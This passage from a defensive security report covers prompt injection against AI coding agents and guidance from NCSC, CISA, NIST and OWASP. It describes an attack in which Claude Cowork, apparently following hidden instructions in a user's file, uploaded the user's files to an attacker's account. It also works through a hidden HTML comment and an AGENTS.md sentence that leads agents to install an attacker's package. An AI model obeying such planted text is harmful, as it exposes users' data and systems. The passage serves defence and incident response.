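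Attackers can also misuse destinations that the network rules allow. In an attack on Claude Cowork, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic API key. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts only the session's own login.

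Anthropic now treats each allowed domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. By that standard, Cursor's default list is permissive, since it includes `github.com`, where anyone can create an account and store data. GitHub's rules can restrict access to a particular path on a site, while Cursor's match only the domain or IP address. Claude Code's proxy also checks only the domain name by default, because it doesn't decrypt the traffic.

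Package registries are the hardest case because an agent often needs them, but anyone can publish there. A rule that allows access to the public Python registry also allows an attacker's package. A company can run its own registry of approved packages and allow access only to that one. A small team may find it easier to install the dependencies in a disposable environment without credentials, then turn off network access before the agent starts work.

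## Official guidance, and combining the controls in one organisation

Few organisations can introduce every control at once, and some controls, such as a company's own package registry, need staff to run them. Government agencies and standards bodies have published advice that can help organisations choose between them. Most of it covers AI agents in general. None of it binds a private company by itself, though a customer's contract could require the company to follow it.

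### What the official guidance recommends

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C advises that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could do. David C also warns against products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

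On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, an approved list of tools and versions, and a person's approval before any high-impact action. Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

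Many coding agents already do more than low-risk work. An agent that can publish a package or read a production password does not fit the agencies' advice, however well it resists prompt injection, so a team following that advice would have to remove those powers.

NIST, the US standards institute, is writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents among those planned. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, both agent overlays were still proposals in late October 2026, and only the overlay for predictive AI had reached the outline stage. (The title uses "Super Intelligence" because a September executive order requires US agencies to write that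 in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) Federal agencies have to use the SP 800-53 catalogue, but it has no agent overlay yet.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, released one for agents in December 2025. More than 100 people contributed to it, according to OWASP (2025). The list's ten risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, compromised components and unexpected code execution, all of which apply to coding agents. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recommends narrow tool permissions, sandboxes, approval of each action, pinned versions and access tokens tied to a single workflow. According to SC Media, the list also recommends "kill switches" that can revoke a compromised tool everywhere at once.

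OWASP also updated its separate list for language model applications in August 2026. OWASP (2026) says the new edition has more links to other frameworks, including NIST's, which should help organisations that already use one of them.

| Guidance | Status | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| David C's post | Advice, aligned with a baseline standard from the European body ETSI | Published research on attacks and defenses |
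| The six agencies' guidance | General advice | Mostly invented scenarios |
| NIST's overlays | No agent overlay published | None yet for agents |
| OWASP's list for agents | Voluntary | Named cases for six of the ten risks in the launch post |
| OWASP's list for language models | Voluntary | Practitioners' votes and 7,714 recorded incidents |

The official recommendations are more confident than the evidence supports. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites cases such as the attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant, but these show only that an attack is possible. OWASP's list for language models draws on more data. Cyber Security News reports that 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to classify, but incidents counted for only 25% of the ranking and votes for about 75%. The ranking therefore reflects what practitioners fear more than how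 often attacks happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first despite relatively few recorded incidents.

### Preventing prompt injection or containing it

None of these publishers promises to prevent prompt injection. David C thinks a complete fix may never exist. The six agencies write that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP's language model list similarly advises developers to assume that an attacker can fool the model, and to build the surrounding software to limit the damage.

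The sources differ more on how much effort to put into filters. The agencies recommend filtering for prompt injection and analysing a text's meaning, and Sotiropoulos lists cleaned-up prompts and "intent firewalls" under prevention. David C would put more effort into limits that don't depend on a model. The UK centre also co-wrote the joint guidance, so this is probably a difference in emphasis. The measured results support David C's approach, since the best detector in the Duke test of rule files missed a fifth of the attacks.

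Sotiropoulos's advice to have a person approve every action is harder to defend. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more approval prompts. OWASP's own list of ten risks includes people's excessive trust in agents. The agencies' narrower rule, which requires a person's approval only for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, fits the evidence better.

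### One pull request, four control points

Suppose an outsider opens a pull request that fixes a real bug. They claim in a hidden HTML comment in the description that the security team has already approved the change. They also add a request to AGENTS.md that agents draw charts with the company's own version of a plotting package. The package is actually the attacker's and is on the public Python registry.

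| Control point | Hidden comment | Sentence in AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change is accepted | A hidden-comment detector flags it. A scan for invisible characters passes it. | Both scans pass it. A text classifier may flag it. The file's hash changes, so its owner has to review it. |
| Before an agent reads | A filter removes it before the CI agent reviews the pull request. | The CI agent loads the accepted AGENTS.md and sees the sentence only as a proposed change. After a merge, developers' agents load it as guidance. |
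| When a command is proposed | The comment is gone. | The agent proposes an ordinary package installation, which a person or a classifier will probably approve. |
| When the command runs | The comment is gone. | The installation fails if the agent can use only approved packages. Otherwise it succeeds, and the sandbox limits what the package can reach. |

The comment is easier to stop than the sentence, provided that the filter covers every tool the CI agent uses to read the pull request. The sentence could get through all four points. The owner of AGENTS.md can stop the attack by asking who controls the package, but if the owner approves the sentence, later hash comparisons won't flag it.

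A list of approved packages would still stop the installation. Without one, the package's code runs in the sandbox, where it can't contact the attacker's server unless someone has allowed that destination. But the agent has also added the package to the project's code. If a colleague merges that change, the package may later run on a server that has real customer data and no sandbox.

An attacker could avoid the package list with a different sentence, such as a request that agents leave out a permission check in new code on the grounds that another service already does it. The agent would not need to install anything or contact an unfamiliar server, so only a review of the finished code could catch the problem.

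The same sentence could also arrive during a build, as in NVIDIA's demonstration, and skip the review of the pull request altogether.

### What a second detector adds

The company might try to catch the sentence by running two text detectors. In the Duke test, PIShield missed 21% of malicious rule files and wrongly flagged 11% of benign ones, while PromptGuard missed 46% and wrongly flagged 5%. Suppose the company reviews any file that either detector flags, and that the detectors' errors are independent.

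An attack gets through only if both detectors miss it:

0.21 × 0.46 = 0.097, or about 10%.

A benign file avoids a false alarm only if both detectors pass it, so the combined false positive rate is

1 − (0.89 × 0.95) = 0.155, or about 15%.

The second detector halves the misses but adds about 40% more false alarms. Take a collection of 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious:

| Rule | Malicious files caught, of 100 | Benign files flagged, of 99,900 |
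|---|---|---|
| PIShield alone | 79 | 10,989 |
| Either detector flags the file | 90 | 15,435 |
| Both detectors flag the file | 43 | 549 |

Reviewing every file that either detector flags catches 11 more attacks but adds 4,446 false alarms, which take about 370 hours to review at five minutes each. Reviewing only files that both flag makes each alarm much more likely to be real, at about one in 14, but misses more than half of the attacks.

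The 10% figure is probably too optimistic, because the detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent. Both look for signs of an attack in the wording, so a malicious instruction that reads like an ordinary coding rule can get past both. They may also share training examples, so they may miss the same new kinds of attack. An attacker who can download both detectors can keep rewriting the instruction until it passes both.

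The combined miss rate is PIShield's 21% multiplied by the share of those missed files that PromptGuard also misses. If that share is 80% instead of 46%, the combined rate is about 17%. If PromptGuard misses all of them, the combined rate stays at 21% and the second detector adds only false alarms. False alarms can overlap too, since a rule file full of commands may trigger both detectors, so the combined false positive rate could be anywhere from 11% to 16%.

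A team can measure how much two text classifiers' failures overlap by running both on the same malicious files and counting the ones that both miss. The agencies recommend overlapping layers to avoid a single point of failure, and a team will usually get more of that protection by adding a different kind of control than by adding a second text classifier. A package list, for example, doesn't depend on how an instruction is worded, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason as a classifier.

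### An order for a small team

A small team should start with limits on the agent, because these work against attacks nobody has seen before. The times below are rough estimates for about five developers who already use GitHub.

| Step | Effort |
|---|---|
| 1. Turn on the agent's sandbox, stop it from retrying commands outside, and protect files that hold credentials | About an hour per machine |
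| 2. Remove unneeded secrets from build pipelines, and narrow the agents' tokens | Half a day to two days |
| 3. Set up a disposable environment for unfamiliar projects | One day |
| 4. Audit the settings that start programs, and name an owner for them and for instruction files | One day, then minutes per change |
| 5. Scan for invisible characters at merge, and remove hidden comments before agents read them | One day |
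| 6. Record approved hashes and compare them before each session | One to two days, then up to two hours a week |

If a pipeline agent reads issues written by outsiders and holds a secret, the team should do step 2 first and switch the agent off until that step is finished, because outsiders can attack the agent at any time.

A team this size does not need a text classifier, because it changes its rule files rarely enough to read every change. The owners also learn what normal guidance looks like by reading the changes. The team usually will not need its own package registry either.

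### An order for a large organisation

A large organisation first has to find its agents. Developers may use several products, and departments may run agents in pipelines that the security team does not know about. Central settings also take longer to introduce, because one wrong rule can interrupt thousands of people's work.

| Step | Effort |
|---|---|
| 1. List the agents in use, their credentials and the pipelines that start them, and switch off the most exposed ones | Two to six weeks |
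| 2. Send managed settings to every machine, requiring sandboxes and blocking unapproved hooks and MCP servers | One to two months, including a trial group |
| 3. Give pipeline agents narrow, short-lived credentials, and move secrets out of their reach | Two to six months |
| 4. Collect logs centrally and practise responding to an attack | One to two months, then permanent staff time |
| 5. Require scans and owners' approval in all repositories | One to three months |
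| 6. Run a registry of approved packages, skills and plugins | Three to six months, then permanent staff |
| 7. Test text detectors on the organisation's own files, and use them to set the order of human review | One month, then continuing review |

These are also estimates, and different teams can work on several steps at once. The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases and giving them more access and independence only as results justify it. An organisation could start with repositories that hold no customer data and no publishing keys. It should also decide in advance what would make it reduce an agent's access, because that is harder to agree on once many people depend on the agent.

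The registry comes late because it takes the most work, but a company whose agents install packages every day may want to set it up earlier. Text detectors come last because every false alarm needs a reviewer. They suit a large organisation better than a small team, since nobody can read every change in thousands of repositories.

### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its requests to other services. Failed requests are worth monitoring too, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an attack working. For example, if a CI agent tries to reach an unknown server and is refused, the request may be an early attempt at an attack that later succeeds.

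For a coding agent, a useful record includes:

- the user's request, and the files, issues and web pages the agent read
- the hash of each instruction file and skill it loaded
- each command, who or what approved it, and whether it ran in the sandbox
- blocked network requests
- changes to settings, permissions and credentials

Investigators can use the list of sources to narrow the search for a planted instruction to the text the agent had already read. They can't rely on the account name, because a hijacked agent acts under its own trusted identity. The agencies point out that this can make its log entries look legitimate.

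The agencies also advise preventing agents from writing to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete the logs. An agent's own record can miss a program that a hook starts before the first prompt, so the organisation also needs its ordinary security software to record which programs start on the machine.

Full logs can contain passwords, private code and the attacker's instructions. Few people should have access to them, and an agent that helps with the investigation should have no tools that would let it act on what it reads. Logs also grow quickly, so a small team could keep the full text for a few weeks, and hashes, commands and network records for a year.

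### After a detection

Most alarms don't require an emergency response. If a scanner flags a pull request before any agent has read it, a maintainer can block the merge, save a copy as evidence, and remove the hidden text. The maintainer should also check whether a CI agent started before the scan finished.

The response has to go much further if an agent followed the text, or if a suspicious program started:

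1. **Isolate the machine.** Stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the network, but don't wipe it yet. In a pipeline, disable the workflow and save its logs, because the runner usually disappears when the job ends.
2. **Replace credentials.** Use a different, clean machine to cancel every password, key and token that the agent or the program could reach, then issue new ones. Start with those that can publish software, change repositories or control cloud services. Creating a new key doesn't help if the old one still works, or if someone creates it on the infected machine, where the program can steal it too.
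3. **Check settings outside the repository.** Look in the home folder for new hooks, MCP servers and changed server addresses in every AI tool, including tools the attack didn't seem to target. Check the editor's settings, login keys, the Downloads folder and the folders above the project as well.
4. **Find out how far it spread.** Search the logs for other sessions that loaded the same file. Review every branch, and any package, pull request or workflow that the stolen credentials could have changed.
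5. **Rebuild and restore.** If an unknown program ran, reinstall the machine from a clean copy. Restore the project from a version that someone reviewed before the attack, and give the agent fewer permissions until the team knows how the attack got through.

The agencies recommend testing the response plan before an attack. A team can do this in an afternoon by planting a harmless instruction in a test project and responding as if an agent had followed it. The exercise should include revoking a real but unimportant token, since teams often discover only then that nobody knows which services use it.
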